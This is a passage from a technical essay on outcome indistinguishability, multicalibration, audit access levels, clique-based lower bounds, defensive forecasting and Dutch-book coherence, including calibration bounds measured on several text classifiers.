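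This holds because any distinguisher A that could tell real outcomes from simulated ones could also be used to guess the real outcomes better than chance. To guess the outcome of x, the guesser tosses a fair coin and gives A the case and the result. If A outputs 1, the guesser keeps the result as the guess, and otherwise reverses it. Let r be the probability that A outputs 1 when given the real outcome, and w the probability when given the opposite one. The toss is right half the time, so the guess is right with probability r/2 + (1 − w)/2. On simulated outcomes, A outputs 1 with probability (r + w)/2, so its advantage is r − (r + w)/2 = (r − w)/2. (If this is negative, swapping A's outputs makes it positive.) The guess is therefore right with probability 1/2 plus the advantage, and a distinguisher with an advantage of 0.1 would let someone without the key read 60% of the messages correctly.

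### What OI does not guarantee

In this example every prediction is off by 1/2, the largest error a constant prediction of 1/2 can have. OI therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor is close to Nature's true probabilities p*. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can produce an incorrect model whose faults no efficient test will find. They compare this with pseudorandom generators, which replace true randomness with a simple deterministic process, whereas here a simple random process replaces deterministic laws that may be very complex.

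Distinguishers with unlimited computing power would force the predictions to be accurate. For any set S of cases, there is a distinguisher that outputs the outcome if the case is in S and 0 if it isn't. Consider two of these, one for the set of cases where the prediction is too low and one for the set where it is too high. Their advantages add up to the average distance between p(x) and p*(x), so a predictor that passes both is off by at most 2ε on average. But the first distinguisher has to recognise the cases where the prediction is too low, and with the encrypted messages that means breaking the code.

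A more direct way to demand accuracy would be to require that the predictions themselves be indistinguishable from Nature's probabilities, which Dwork and colleagues call prediction indistinguishability. The distinguisher receives a case x, its real outcome y and a number q, and must decide whether q is p*(x) or p(x). One simple distinguisher outputs 1 with probability (q − y)². Its average probability of outputting 1 is E[(p*(x) − y)²] if q is Nature's probability, and is higher by exactly E[(p*(x) − p(x))²] if q is the prediction, because the mean of y given x is p*(x). A predictor can therefore pass even this simple test only if its predictions are close to p*. In the encrypted-message example, Nature's probabilities have a squared error of 0 and the constant prediction has one of 1/4. Dwork and colleagues also remark that the requirement is odd, since nobody ever observes p*.

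### Distinguishers and forecasting tests

Statisticians and economists have studied a different kind of test since the 1980s. A forecasting test takes a whole history of predictions and outcomes, such as a year of rain forecasts, and returns pass or fail. A history is natural if chance produced each outcome with the stated probability, and a meaningful test must pass natural histories with high probability. Calibration tests are of this kind. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that for any such test, there is a forecasting method that passes at least as often as the natural history least likely to pass, even if the forecaster knows nothing about how the outcomes are actually produced.

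A predictor only has to make a distinguisher output 1 as often on simulated outcomes as on real ones. Neither output means "pass" or "fail" by itself. Suppose a distinguisher takes data on many patients from two hospitals, estimates the survival rate at each, and outputs 0 with a probability equal to the difference between the rates. If the real rates are 80% and 50%, it outputs 1 with probability 0.7. If a predictor gave every patient at both hospitals a 65% chance of survival, the distinguisher would output 1 every time on the simulated outcomes. That would be a perfect score if 1 meant "pass", but the gap between 1 and 0.7 shows that the simulated outcomes differ from the real ones.

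Dwork and colleagues show that prediction indistinguishability and OI are equivalent when the only distinguishers are tests that every natural history passes with high probability.

### Four levels of access

How much a distinguisher can find out depends on what it may see of the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or simulated, and tries to tell which. There are four versions:

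1. No access. The board sees only the files and the outcomes.
2. Sample access. The board also sees the program's prediction for each patient whose file it receives.
3. Oracle access. The board can run the program on any other patient, real or invented.
4. Code access. The board can read the program.

Each level includes the ones before it, since a board can ignore what it sees, and someone with the code can run it.

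Queries add power only if the board chooses them after it has seen the file. Suppose the board queries the program as much as it likes beforehand, but can keep only t bits of notes. There are 2^t possible sets of notes, and each gives a sample-access distinguisher with those notes built in. A predictor that fools all of these distinguishers also fools the board. The extra distinguishers are circuits of the same size as before, so this kind of audit belongs to the second level.

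Examining many files together gives a distinguisher limited extra power. Suppose it can tell m real files from m simulated ones with advantage ε. If the real outcomes are replaced with simulated ones, one file at a time, the m steps together change its probability of outputting 1 by at least ε, so some step changes it by at least ε/m. A single-file distinguisher can gain this ε/m advantage by putting its own file in that position and filling the other positions with real and simulated files as required, which it can produce using oracle access and a supply of real files. A predictor that passes every single-file distinguisher of a given size with error ε/m therefore passes the m-file ones with error ε.

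### From distinguishers to groups and back

At the first two levels, OI turns out to be multiaccuracy and multicalibration in another form. An outcome has only two possible values, so everything A does with it is contained in the difference a(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), which is 1, 0 or −1. If outcome 1 has probability u, then A outputs 1 with probability A(x, 0) + a(x)u. The real probability is p*(x) and the simulated one is p(x), so A's advantage is

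|E[a(x)(y − p(x))]|.

This test is the kind that defines multiaccuracy. It is a function of the case that multiplies the error, and one can also read it as a bet.

A group g defines a distinguisher A that outputs 1 if the case is in g and the outcome is 1. In the clinic example, half the population smokes and 70% of the smokers are ill, so the distinguisher for smokers outputs 1 on 35% of the real cases. If the predictor gives everyone 0.45, the distinguisher outputs 1 on 22.5% of the simulated cases. Its advantage of 0.125 is the error among smokers, 0.25, times their share of the population. A fixed ε therefore allows larger errors in smaller groups, as a fixed bound on the multicalibration error does.

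In the other direction, every distinguisher A defines two groups: the cases where A outputs 1 when given outcome 1, and the cases where it outputs 1 when given outcome 0. A's advantage is at most the sum of the predictor's errors in these groups. Running A is enough to check whether a case belongs to either group, so efficient distinguishers give groups that are efficient to recognise, and the reverse also holds.

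With sample access, a can also depend on the prediction, so the distinguisher can separately test the people in a group who received a particular value. This is the step from multiaccuracy to multicalibration. In the earlier example, all members of a group have a true risk of 1/2 but receive predictions of 1 or 0. A distinguisher given only group membership and outcomes cannot tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones. One that is also given the predictions can output 1 whenever the outcome contradicts the prediction, which happens for half of the real patients but never in the simulation.

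The correspondence is exact for the multicalibration error, which is the largest result among all tests that assign a plus or minus sign to each predicted value within a group. Each test has its own distinguisher, which outputs 0 outside the group. Inside the group, the distinguisher outputs the outcome where the sign is plus and 1 minus the outcome where the sign is minus.

The translation shows that, for a single case and its prediction, OI requires nothing beyond multicalibration, even though multicalibration appears to concern only averages in groups and OI every possible way of noticing a difference. The third and fourth levels cannot be translated into a fixed list of groups, because the groups then depend on how the predictor behaves on other cases.

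### How large the predictor has to be

A predictor that passes exists at every level, and its size doesn't depend on how complicated Nature is. One can build it by repeated correction, as in multicalibration, with distinguishers in place of groups. Suppose a distinguisher A has an advantage greater than ε against the current predictor p. The correction adds εa(x) to each prediction if E[a(x)(y − p(x))] is positive and subtracts it if negative. This reduces the mean squared distance from p* by at least 2ε·ε − ε² = ε². By the same counting argument as before, a predictor that starts at 1/2 needs at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, which is 25 for an error of 0.1.

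Dwork and colleagues build the predictor in stages and let distinguishers at the upper levels query the current version at each stage. This avoids the apparent circularity of querying a predictor that doesn't exist yet. If no distinguisher succeeds against the current version, the construction stops. Otherwise, a correction moves the predictor closer to p*, which passes every distinguisher because its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones.

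The number of corrections is the same at every level, but the cost of storing one differs greatly.

| Access | What the distinguisher sees besides the case and outcome | Equivalent standard | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Multiaccuracy | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample | The prediction for this case | Multicalibration | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle | Answers to q queries about any cases | None | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
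| Code | The whole program | None | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

Here s is the size of the circuits that compute the distinguishers, d is the number of bits that describe a case, and O(...) leaves out constant factors.

At the first two levels, the predictor grows as it does in multicalibration. Each correction adds a piece of about size s, for a total size of O(s/ε²). The only prediction a piece may need is the current one for the same case, which the circuit has already computed.

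With oracle access, the distinguisher can query the predictor on q other cases. The corrected predictor's circuit must contain a copy of the current predictor to answer each query, so each correction multiplies the size by about q. After O(1/ε²) corrections, the predictor has size s·q^O(1/ε²). If ε is 0.1 and each distinguisher makes ten queries, 25 corrections produce a circuit with about 10²⁵ copies of the first piece, compared with a few dozen pieces under sample access.

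Code access leads to even larger predictors, because the distinguishers grow with the predictor. A distinguisher of fixed size could not read a long program, so Dwork and colleagues let its size be (d + n)^k, where n is the length of the predictor's program and k is fixed. Each correction builds the distinguisher into the new predictor, so the new length is roughly the k-th power of the old one. After t corrections the length is about d^(k^t), which is d^(2^O(1/ε²)) when t is of order 1/ε².

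For a fixed ε this bound is still polynomial in d, but the guarantee has little practical value. With k = 2 and 25 corrections, the exponent is 2²⁵, or about 34 million. A table that lists the right probability for every possible description has 2^d entries, so the bound is smaller than the table only if a description has more than about a billion bits.

### A chain of ever harder functions

These bounds show only that enormous predictors are sufficient, so a cleverer construction might have used smaller ones. In most of cryptography, imitating an object well enough to fool efficient observers takes only somewhat more computing power than the observers have. Dwork and colleagues give evidence that this is not true when the distinguishers have oracle access to the predictor. They construct a Nature and a class of fast distinguishers for which any predictor that passes must be very slow.

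In the construction, a case can be thought of as a network of n people, some of whom know one another. A k-clique is a set of k people who all know each other. The obvious way to count k-cliques is to try every set of k people, which takes about n^k steps. Someone who can already count (k − 1)-cliques can instead count those among each person's acquaintances. Each of these forms a k-clique together with that person. The sum of the n counts includes every k-clique once for each of its k members, so dividing it by k gives the number of k-cliques. This method takes n questions about smaller cliques and about n³ steps to write the questions down.

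Now divide the cases into parts, so that the outcome depends on the number of 3-cliques in the first part, the number of 4-cliques in the second, and so on. The first distinguisher counts the 3-cliques and outputs 1 if the outcome agrees with the count. It always outputs 1 on real outcomes in the first part, so the predictor's simulated outcomes must nearly always agree with the count too. The predictor must therefore count 3-cliques correctly in almost every case in this part.

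The second distinguisher checks outcomes that depend on 4-cliques. It queries the predictor about the 3-cliques among each person's acquaintances, combines the answers, and compares the result with the outcome, so it doesn't have to count 4-cliques itself. If the predictor's answers about 3-cliques are correct, they can be used to check its answers about 4-cliques, so it must get those right as well. The third distinguisher uses the answers about 4-cliques to check those about 5-cliques. Each distinguisher stays fast however long the chain gets, but the predictor has to count larger and larger cliques.

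The argument needs some changes to work. The outcome must be a single bit, but a count may have many digits, so Dwork and colleagues use a standard technique from cryptography. They take a random selection of the count's binary digits and let the outcome be whether it contains an odd number of ones. This bit is about as hard to predict as the whole count. The predictor may also return numbers between 0 and 1, so the distinguisher rounds them.

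A harder problem is that OI tolerates occasional errors. If 1% of the answers are wrong, independently of one another, a distinguisher that needs a hundred answers will receive at least one wrong answer about 63% of the time, and the errors would multiply along the chain. Goldreich and Rothblum had proved shortly before that one can count the cliques in a particular network by asking about several random networks and combining the answers in a way that corrects for the mistakes. A predictor that is right about most networks can therefore help to answer questions about any network.

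The third level thus lets a fast observer check a reasoner's answers to related questions against one another, much as a bookie combines bets on related claims. Passing these checks can require far more computation than carrying them out. Dwork and colleagues see a political argument in this result, because courts in the United States often use programs that predict risk, and an auditor who can query such a program can perform stronger tests than one who sees only its past predictions. But Dwork and colleagues constructed their Nature to make queries useful, so how much queries reveal about an actual program is an empirical question.

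### Two assumptions behind the lower bounds

The result is conditional because nobody has proved that counting large cliques is as slow as it seems. The first assumption is that, for some constant α > 0, no randomised algorithm counts k-cliques among n people in substantially fewer than n^(αk) steps. Under this assumption, Dwork and colleagues construct distinguishers that run in about d³ steps on networks of d people and make about d queries. Then no predictor that runs in substantially fewer than d^(αk) steps can satisfy OI with an error of 1/(100k). The error has to shrink as the chain gets longer because a mistake confined to one part of the population affects only a small share of the cases.

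The predictor needs at least about d^Ω(1/ε) steps, where Ω(1/ε) means at least a constant times 1/ε. The construction above takes d^O(1/ε²) steps when the number of queries is polynomial in d, so the upper and lower bounds don't match. The lower bound still rules out a running time that is a fixed polynomial in the distinguishers' running time and 1/ε. If the best known clique-counting algorithms are optimal, passing the tests is about as hard as computing p*.

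The second assumption is that BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The chain here is built from a problem at least as hard as everything in PSPACE, which Trevisan and Vadhan designed so that larger instances reduce to smaller ones and particular instances reduce to random ones. If the two classes differ, there are a Nature and a polynomial number of polynomial-time distinguishers that no polynomial-time predictor can satisfy. This assumption is milder than the first, but the conclusion is also weaker, because the allowed error shrinks as the descriptions of cases get longer, and generating Nature's cases and outcomes may take exponential time.

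### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A common reason for believing that cliques are hard to find was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is the hypothesis that 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each claim mentions at most three basic facts, takes at least 2^(cn) steps with n basic facts, for some constant c > 0. If so, no algorithm can find a k-clique in a graph with n vertices in f(k)·n^o(k) steps for any computable function f, where o(k) grows more slowly than k. Counting cliques is at least as hard as finding one, since a count above zero means that a clique exists. A version of ETH for randomised algorithms would support the clique-counting assumption in the same way.

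In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input and that also counts the solutions. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps. He also points out that the consequences of ETH may still be true even though ETH is false.

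The refutation removes this support for the clique-counting assumption but does not refute the assumption itself. The search for a k-clique can be written as a satisfiability problem, but the new algorithms don't simply carry over to it. Naming one of n people takes about log₂n yes-or-no variables, so naming k people takes about k·log₂n. Trying all combinations takes n^k steps. An algorithm that was subexponential in the number of variables would reduce this to n^o(k), which the assumption excludes. But the new algorithms work only for clauses of a fixed length, and a clause that forbids choosing two particular people who don't know each other contains 2·log₂n variables. Splitting these clauses into short ones adds new variables for every such pair, which eliminates the saving.

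Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes this obstacle for a related problem, k×k Clique. The people stand in k rows of k, and the clique must contain one person from each row. Stefan Szeider has proposed assuming outright that no deterministic algorithm solves this problem in 2^o(k log k) steps. This hypothesis would again rule out finding k-cliques in f(k)·n^o(k) steps, and Molter reports that the new algorithms are not known to refute it. It is an imperfect replacement for the assumption about counting, which also covers randomised algorithms.

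Known algorithms designed for cliques also have exponents proportional to k. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) gives a time of about n^(ωk/3) for finding k-cliques by fast matrix multiplication, with ω at most 9/4, so the exponent is at most 0.75k. This is much faster than trying every set of k vertices, but it is compatible with the clique-counting assumption for any α up to 3/4.

Other hypotheses recover only part of what ETH provided. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out algorithms that solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−δ)) steps for any constant δ > 0, and the new algorithms are not that fast. But the bounds that follow from it do not distinguish between exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor, so they cannot establish an exponent proportional to k for cliques. The assumption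 in Molter's title is that no algorithm finds k-cliques in f(k)·n^c steps with the same c for every k. This implies that the exponent grows with k, but not how fast.

Dwork and colleagues mention that algebraic versions of k-SUM and k-orthogonal vectors could also form the chain. 3SUM, the k = 3 case of k-SUM, is the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers had conjectured that this takes about n² steps, but Bill Gasarch reports an algorithm from Anthropic that takes n^1.9992 in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The hypothesis that supported the hardness of orthogonal vectors was also refuted in 2026, along with ETH. A saving as small as the one for 3SUM would hardly matter here, because the chain needs only that the exponents keep growing from one link to the next.

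The refutation makes no practical difference for inputs of any realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses.

The lower bound that assumes BPP ≠ PSPACE is unaffected. It never used ETH, and an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes slightly less than exponential time is far from a polynomial one. Even a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT is not known to imply that everything in PSPACE can be solved efficiently. So there is still good reason to think that some worlds have no efficient predictor that passes all efficient tests with queries. It is less certain than it seemed before October 2026 how fast the required computation must grow as the allowed error shrinks.

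### When the description of a case gets richer

All four levels take the description of each case as given. A predictor may pass the tests because the description lacks the relevant information, or because extracting it takes too much computation. Even a detailed description can lack the relevant information. Dwork and colleagues observe that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but doesn't determine whether that person will repay a loan.

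A predictor that had passed can therefore fail when new information is added. Suppose someone adds the key, a few hundred bits, to the description of each encrypted message. A distinguisher can now decrypt the message and output 1 if it matches the outcome. The message always matches the real outcome, but it matches an outcome simulated from the prediction 1/2 only half the time. The predictions haven't changed, and no efficient test could refute them before the key was added, but they now fail by the largest margin possible for a constant prediction of 1/2.

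When the files grow, the correction procedure can continue from the old predictor with distinguishers that use the longer descriptions. If p* stands for the probabilities given everything that could ever enter the file, each correction still reduces the squared distance from p* by at least ε². The limit of 1/(4ε²) corrections therefore applies to all versions of the file combined. With an allowed error of 0.1, the procedure makes at most 25 corrections in total, no matter how often the files grow.

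## How the tests compare with Dutch-book coherence

All the tests so far, from calibration to outcome indistinguishability (OI), check whether the average of a(x, p(x))·(y − p(x)) is close to zero. This product is also the profit of a bettor who buys *a* shares at price p, paying ap and collecting ay. If *a* is negative, the bettor sells. The profit in a Dutch book is a sum of such terms. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) writes each term as c(A − π), for a stake c on an event A with probability π.

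In the clinic that assigns everyone a risk of 0.45, a bettor could pay 0.45 per smoker for a share that pays 1 if that smoker falls ill. Since 70% of smokers fall ill, the bettor's average profit is 0.25 per smoker, which equals the predictor's error among smokers. A predictor passes a test class with error ε if no bettor who takes stakes from that class earns more than ε per case. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) justifies one family of calibration standards in a similar way, by actuarial fairness, the principle that a price should match the average loss it covers.

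The standards differ in what the bettor may use to choose the stake, and in what counts as winning.

| Standard | What the stake may depend on | What the bettor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The price | A profit on average over real outcomes |
| Multiaccuracy | The case, through a limited computation | The same |
| Multicalibration, OI with sample access | The case and its price, through a limited computation | The same |
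| OI with oracle access | Also the prices of other cases | The same |
| Dutch-book coherence | All prices and every truth of logic | A profit in every possible world |

De Finetti's bettor has unlimited computing power but must win whatever happens. The multicalibration bettor can compute much less, but may lose money on the 30% of smokers who stay healthy as long as it wins more than that on the rest. Each bettor has an advantage the other lacks, so neither Dutch-book coherence nor multicalibration implies the other.

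### Setting prices against a bettor who learns

The betting view also gives a simple way to pass the tests when cases arrive one at a time and an adversary chooses the outcomes. Collina and colleagues imagine a "hater" who bets against the forecaster and learns from experience which tests pay. The forecaster knows the hater's method and sets each price so that the hater can expect no gain.

Let T be the list of tests. It contains the negative of every test on it, because a bettor can sell as well as buy. The bettor divides one unit of stake among the tests. After each round, the bettor multiplies the weight of each test by e^(ηg), where g is the profit the test would have made and η is a small positive number, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. In each round:

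1. The forecaster sees the case and the bettor's current weights, and works out how many shares the bettor would buy in total at each possible price.
2. The forecaster chooses a price, at random if need be, at which the bettor's expected profit is zero or less whatever the outcome.
3. Nature reveals the outcome, and the bettor adjusts the weights.

A forecaster who knew the true chance of rain could announce it, and no bettor would gain on average. Collina and colleagues use von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that a forecaster who doesn't know the chance can do as well. With only two outcomes, a suitable price is easy to find directly. Suppose the forecaster uses the prices 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. If the bettor would buy at 1, the forecaster announces 1, because a share that costs 1 never makes a profit. If the bettor would sell at 0, the forecaster announces 0. Otherwise the bettor buys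 at 0 and sells at 1, so at some pair of neighbouring prices the bettor buys at the lower and sells at the higher. Say the bettor buys α shares at the lower price and sells β at the higher one. The forecaster announces the lower price with probability β/(α + β) and the higher one with probability α/(α + β). The expected number of shares bought is then αβ/(α + β), and so is the expected number sold. The bettor's expected gain therefore doesn't depend on the outcome. It is the difference between the two prices on at most half a share, which is at most 1/(2m) per round and becomes negligible with a fine enough grid.

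A short calculation turns this into a bound on the error. Give every test an account that starts at 1 and grows by the factor e^(ηg) in each round, so that the weights are the accounts' shares of the total. If the bettor's combined profit in a round is J, the total grows by a factor of at most e^(ηJ + η²/2), because every g lies between −1 and 1. (This step is Hoeffding's lemma.) The account of the most profitable test ends at e^(ηG), where G is that test's total profit over n rounds, and it can't exceed the sum of all the accounts, which started at |T|. Taking logarithms gives

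G ≤ ΣJ + (ln|T|)/η + nη/2.

The forecaster keeps the expected value of ΣJ at zero, apart from the error due to the grid. With η = √(2 ln|T|/n), the other two terms add up to √(2n ln|T|). Dividing by n gives a bound of √(2 ln|T|/n) on the expected error on the worst test. Bringing this bound down to 0.05 takes about 5,500 rounds for a thousand tests and about 11,000 for a million.

The bettor's rule is an old learning algorithm called Hedge, and *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023) states a guarantee of the same order for it. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) proves a general version, in which a learner balancing d goals falls short of the benchmark on the worst goal by at most 4√(2 ln d/n). The bettor must update every weight in every round, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of tests. For some infinite classes, a method exists that avoids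 this, and *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends it to outcomes with more than two values.

Randomizing the forecast matters for tests that jump at some price. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) recall the standard example in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. The forecaster must announce a single number, and Nature makes it rain exactly when that number is 0.5 or less. A bettor who buys at 0.5 or below and sells above it earns at least 0.5 every day. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin to choose between 0.50 and 0.51, and Nature must choose the weather before the toss, the same bettor earns 0.005 a day on average.

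Gupta and Ramdas instead have the forecaster announce two neighbouring prices 2ε apart, like a dealer who buys and sells at slightly different prices. If it rains, the higher price counts; otherwise, the lower one does. Even if Nature sees both prices beforehand, the calibration error after n rounds exceeds ε by at most 1/(2εn), which is 0.01 after a thousand rounds if ε is 0.05. With a single random price, the excess shrinks only as 1/√n in the worst case.

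If every stake changes continuously with the price, the forecaster does not need to randomize or quote a spread. The bettor's total stake is then zero at some price between one where the bettor buys and one where the bettor sells, and the forecaster loses nothing at that price. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) finds this price by binary search. It uses defensive forecasting, a method that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. *Predictions as statements and decisions* says this method ensures that a sceptic's "capital never increases".

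Passing the tests requires no insight into the weather, so the guarantee is only as strong as the list of tests. If the only test is whether the forecasts are right on average, Perdomo and Recht's algorithm predicts each day, with certainty, whatever happened the day before. After n days the average forecast is within 1/n of the average outcome, although the forecast may be completely wrong on most days.

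### Coherent but wrong, calibrated but incoherent

A coherent predictor can fail even the simplest tests. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. This person's prices all come from one probability distribution, so no Dutch book exists. But a bettor who buys rain shares on even days, when they cost nothing, and sells them on odd days, when they cost 1, never loses and soon makes money. This profit depends on the weather, whereas de Finetti's bettor must be sure to profit whatever the weather.

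In the other direction, Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example of a predictor that is calibrated but incoherent. For each case, it gives one probability for A and another for "not A". These are 0 and 1/2 in half the cases and 1 and 1/2 in the other half, and A is true exactly in the second half. The probabilities for A are calibrated because they are always right. The probability for "not A" is always 1/2, and "not A" is true half the time, so it is calibrated too. Yet the two probabilities add up to 1/2 or 3/2 instead of 1, so there is a Dutch book in every case.

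A bettor who tests the second answer for calibration sees a price of 1/2 in every case, so the bettor must buy in all of them or sell in all of them. Either way, the gains and losses cancel. To profit, the bettor must know which half a case belongs to, and could learn this from a group that separates the two halves or from the predictor's other answer.

Calibration does force coherence on average. If every answer is calibrated, the average answer to each question equals the frequency of the event, and the frequencies of events in one population come from a single probability distribution. In the example, the average answers are 1/2 and 1/2. If a predictor's answers to "A?" and "not A?" add up to 1.19 on average, its answers to at least one of the two questions must be miscalibrated.

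### Stakes that depend on all the answers

Suppose the predictor answers m logically related questions about each case. The answers p₁, …, pₘ form a bundle, and y₁, …, yₘ are the real outcomes. A bettor may now look at the case and the whole bundle before choosing a stake aᵢ between −1 and 1 on every question. The profit, averaged over the questions, is

(1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ).

As before, the bettor's sure profit in a case is the smallest value of this sum over all possible worlds, which may be negative.

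Suppose the predictor passes all such tests in some class with error ε, so that no bettor in the class earns more than ε per case on real outcomes. Then no bettor in the class has an average sure profit above ε either. The real outcomes are logically consistent, so the actual world is one of the possible worlds. In each case, a bettor's sure profit is its profit in the worst possible world, which is at most its profit in the actual world. The actual profit averages at most ε, so the sure profit does too.

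The bookie's strategy from the rain example works for the questions "A?" and "not A?", earning a sure profit per question of half the distance between the sum of the prices and 1. If the class includes this bettor and ε is 0.01, then to pass, a predictor must give answers whose sum differs from 1 by at most 0.02 on average. The predictor that answers 0 and 1/2 or 1 and 1/2 has an average difference of 0.5, so it fails badly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the same pair of questions to look for Dutch books against language models.

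Finding the worst world for a longer bundle can require a hard search, but the result holds even if nobody does that search. The bettor needn't know that a profit is sure, and the forecaster needn't know which bundles are incoherent. The class only has to contain a bettor whose stakes happen to be right. If it does, an auditor who only records who makes money also limits the predictor's incoherence, without having to think about logic.

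Bundle tests are a modest form of oracle access. If each pair of a case and a question counts as a separate case, the bettor queries the predictor on a few closely related cases before betting. A forecaster can also pass bundle tests online. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) treats forecasters who predict a list of numbers and must be right on average for each event in a given collection. These events may depend on the entire list. The predictions may come from any bounded, closed convex set, such as the set of coherent predictions. A forecaster who can compute with that set could stay inside it and be exactly coherent, which is practical when there are few worlds.

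The bundle tests can miss incoherence that occurs only in rare cases, because the bound, like the multicalibration error, is only an average. A bettor who can recognise sure profits, and who otherwise stays out of the market, limits this a little, because a sure profit of δ or more can then occur in at most a fraction ε/δ of cases, or 10% if ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.1. The tests also miss incoherence between questions that nobody asks together, since it never enters a bundle. De Finetti's standard, by contrast, covers every claim that the reasoner would be willing to price.

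The third kind is incoherence that only bettors outside the class can exploit. Suppose the encrypted messages that determine the outcomes use a public key. Each message then follows mathematically from the encrypted text and the key, so each case has only one possible world. A bettor with unlimited computing power makes a sure profit of 1/2 on every share priced at 1/2, while efficient bettors earn almost nothing if the encryption is good. Because the actual world is the only possible one, it is also the worst one, and settling the bet in either gives the same result. The tests then differ from Dutch-book coherence only in the bettor's computing power and the averaging over cases.

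### What incoherent answers prove about calibration

The inequality between the worst world and the actual one also lets an auditor put a lower bound on a predictor's calibration error using only its answers, without any outcomes. The auditor lets a bettor stake on each bundle and credits the bettor with the worst world's profit. Real outcomes would have paid at least as much, so if the average credited profit is positive, the calibration error is at least that large.

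Kato proves that this method finds everything that can be found without outcomes, provided the predictor produces only finitely many different bundles. When betting on each question, the bettor may be allowed to see nothing, the answer to that question, or the whole bundle. Each choice has a matching calibration error, which compares answers with outcomes after grouping the cases by the permitted information. The smallest such error, over all logically possible assignments of outcomes to the cases, equals the largest average worst-world profit that a bettor with that information can make. The inequality above proves one direction. The other follows from linear programming duality, where choosing the assignment of outcomes is one problem and choosing the stakes is its dual.

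The example below shows how much a bettor's sure profit depends on the information the bettor may use. The predictor gives the following answers in four equally common kinds of cases. The third column gives the best strategy for a bettor who sets the stake on each question from that question's price alone. The last two columns give the sure profit per question for this bettor and for one who sees both prices.

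| Price of A | Price of not A | Bets from separate prices | Sure profit from separate prices | Sure profit from both prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Buy A | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | Sell A | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | Buy both | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | Sell both | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Average | | | 1/16 | 3/16 |

The average prices are 1/2 and 1/2, so a bettor with constant stakes gains nothing. A bettor who sees each price separately can't profit from the price 1/2 for "not A", which is too low once and too high once, but can still prove a calibration error of at least 1/16. The answers don't imply a larger error. Suppose A is true exactly when its price is 1. Then the price of A is always right, and the price 1/2 for "not A" is right on average. The prices 3/4 and 1/4 for "not A" each occur in a quarter of the cases and are off by 1/4, so the error is 1/8 for "not A" and 1/16 averaged over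 the two questions.

The average distance between the bundles and the coherent set is 3/16. This is a valid lower bound on the predictor's miscalibration only for the stricter error that groups cases by both answers. For calibration in the ordinary sense, the lower bound that follows from the answers is a third as large, 1/16.

An auditor cannot tell from any of these bounds which question has the wrong answers. If the answers to "A?" and "not A?" add up to 1.19 on average, then for either question there is a possible assignment of outcomes that makes its answers perfectly calibrated and puts all the error on the other. For calibration of separate answers, the auditor knows only that at least one question has an error as large as the bound.

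The bound for the bettor who sees separate prices is also unstable. It is zero in the earlier example, where the prices are (0, 1/2) and (1, 1/2). If the predictor instead gives (0, 0.499) and (1, 0.501), the bettor can tell from the second price alone which kind of case it is, and the bound jumps to just over 1/4. Rounding the prices to two decimals brings it back to zero. Kato therefore lets stakes change only gradually with the price. The resulting bound changes smoothly with the prices and is positive whenever the unrestricted bound is, but it can be far smaller.

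Kato applied this version to four predictors that classify texts: Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text; Eikos-4B, an open model of the same kind; Qwen3.5-4B, the language model underlying Eikos; and a DeBERTa classifier. For each AG News text, the bundle contained 12 answers, from one question asking which of the four categories the text belonged to and two questions about each category, asking whether the text belonged to it and whether it didn't. For DBpedia-14, which has 14 categories, the bundle contained 47 answers, including some to questions about combinations of categories. Kato fixed the method in advance and used between 2,000 and 10,000 texts per predictor. The table shows lower bounds on the calibration error, averaged over the bundle and computed from the answers without any outcomes. All seven bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

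| Predictor | AG News | DBpedia-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | Not tested |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

In a pilot with 200 texts, Jev did not meet the main study's criterion on DBpedia-14. In the other seven combinations, the bound first became positive after 170 to 1,580 texts. Kato also estimated the calibration errors from the true categories, and the bounds were about half to nine tenths of those estimates. So on these bundles, checking the answers against one another revealed a large part of the miscalibration. Bettors with constant stakes did about as well as those who looked at the prices, which suggests that most of the detectable fault came from answers that were incoherent even on average.

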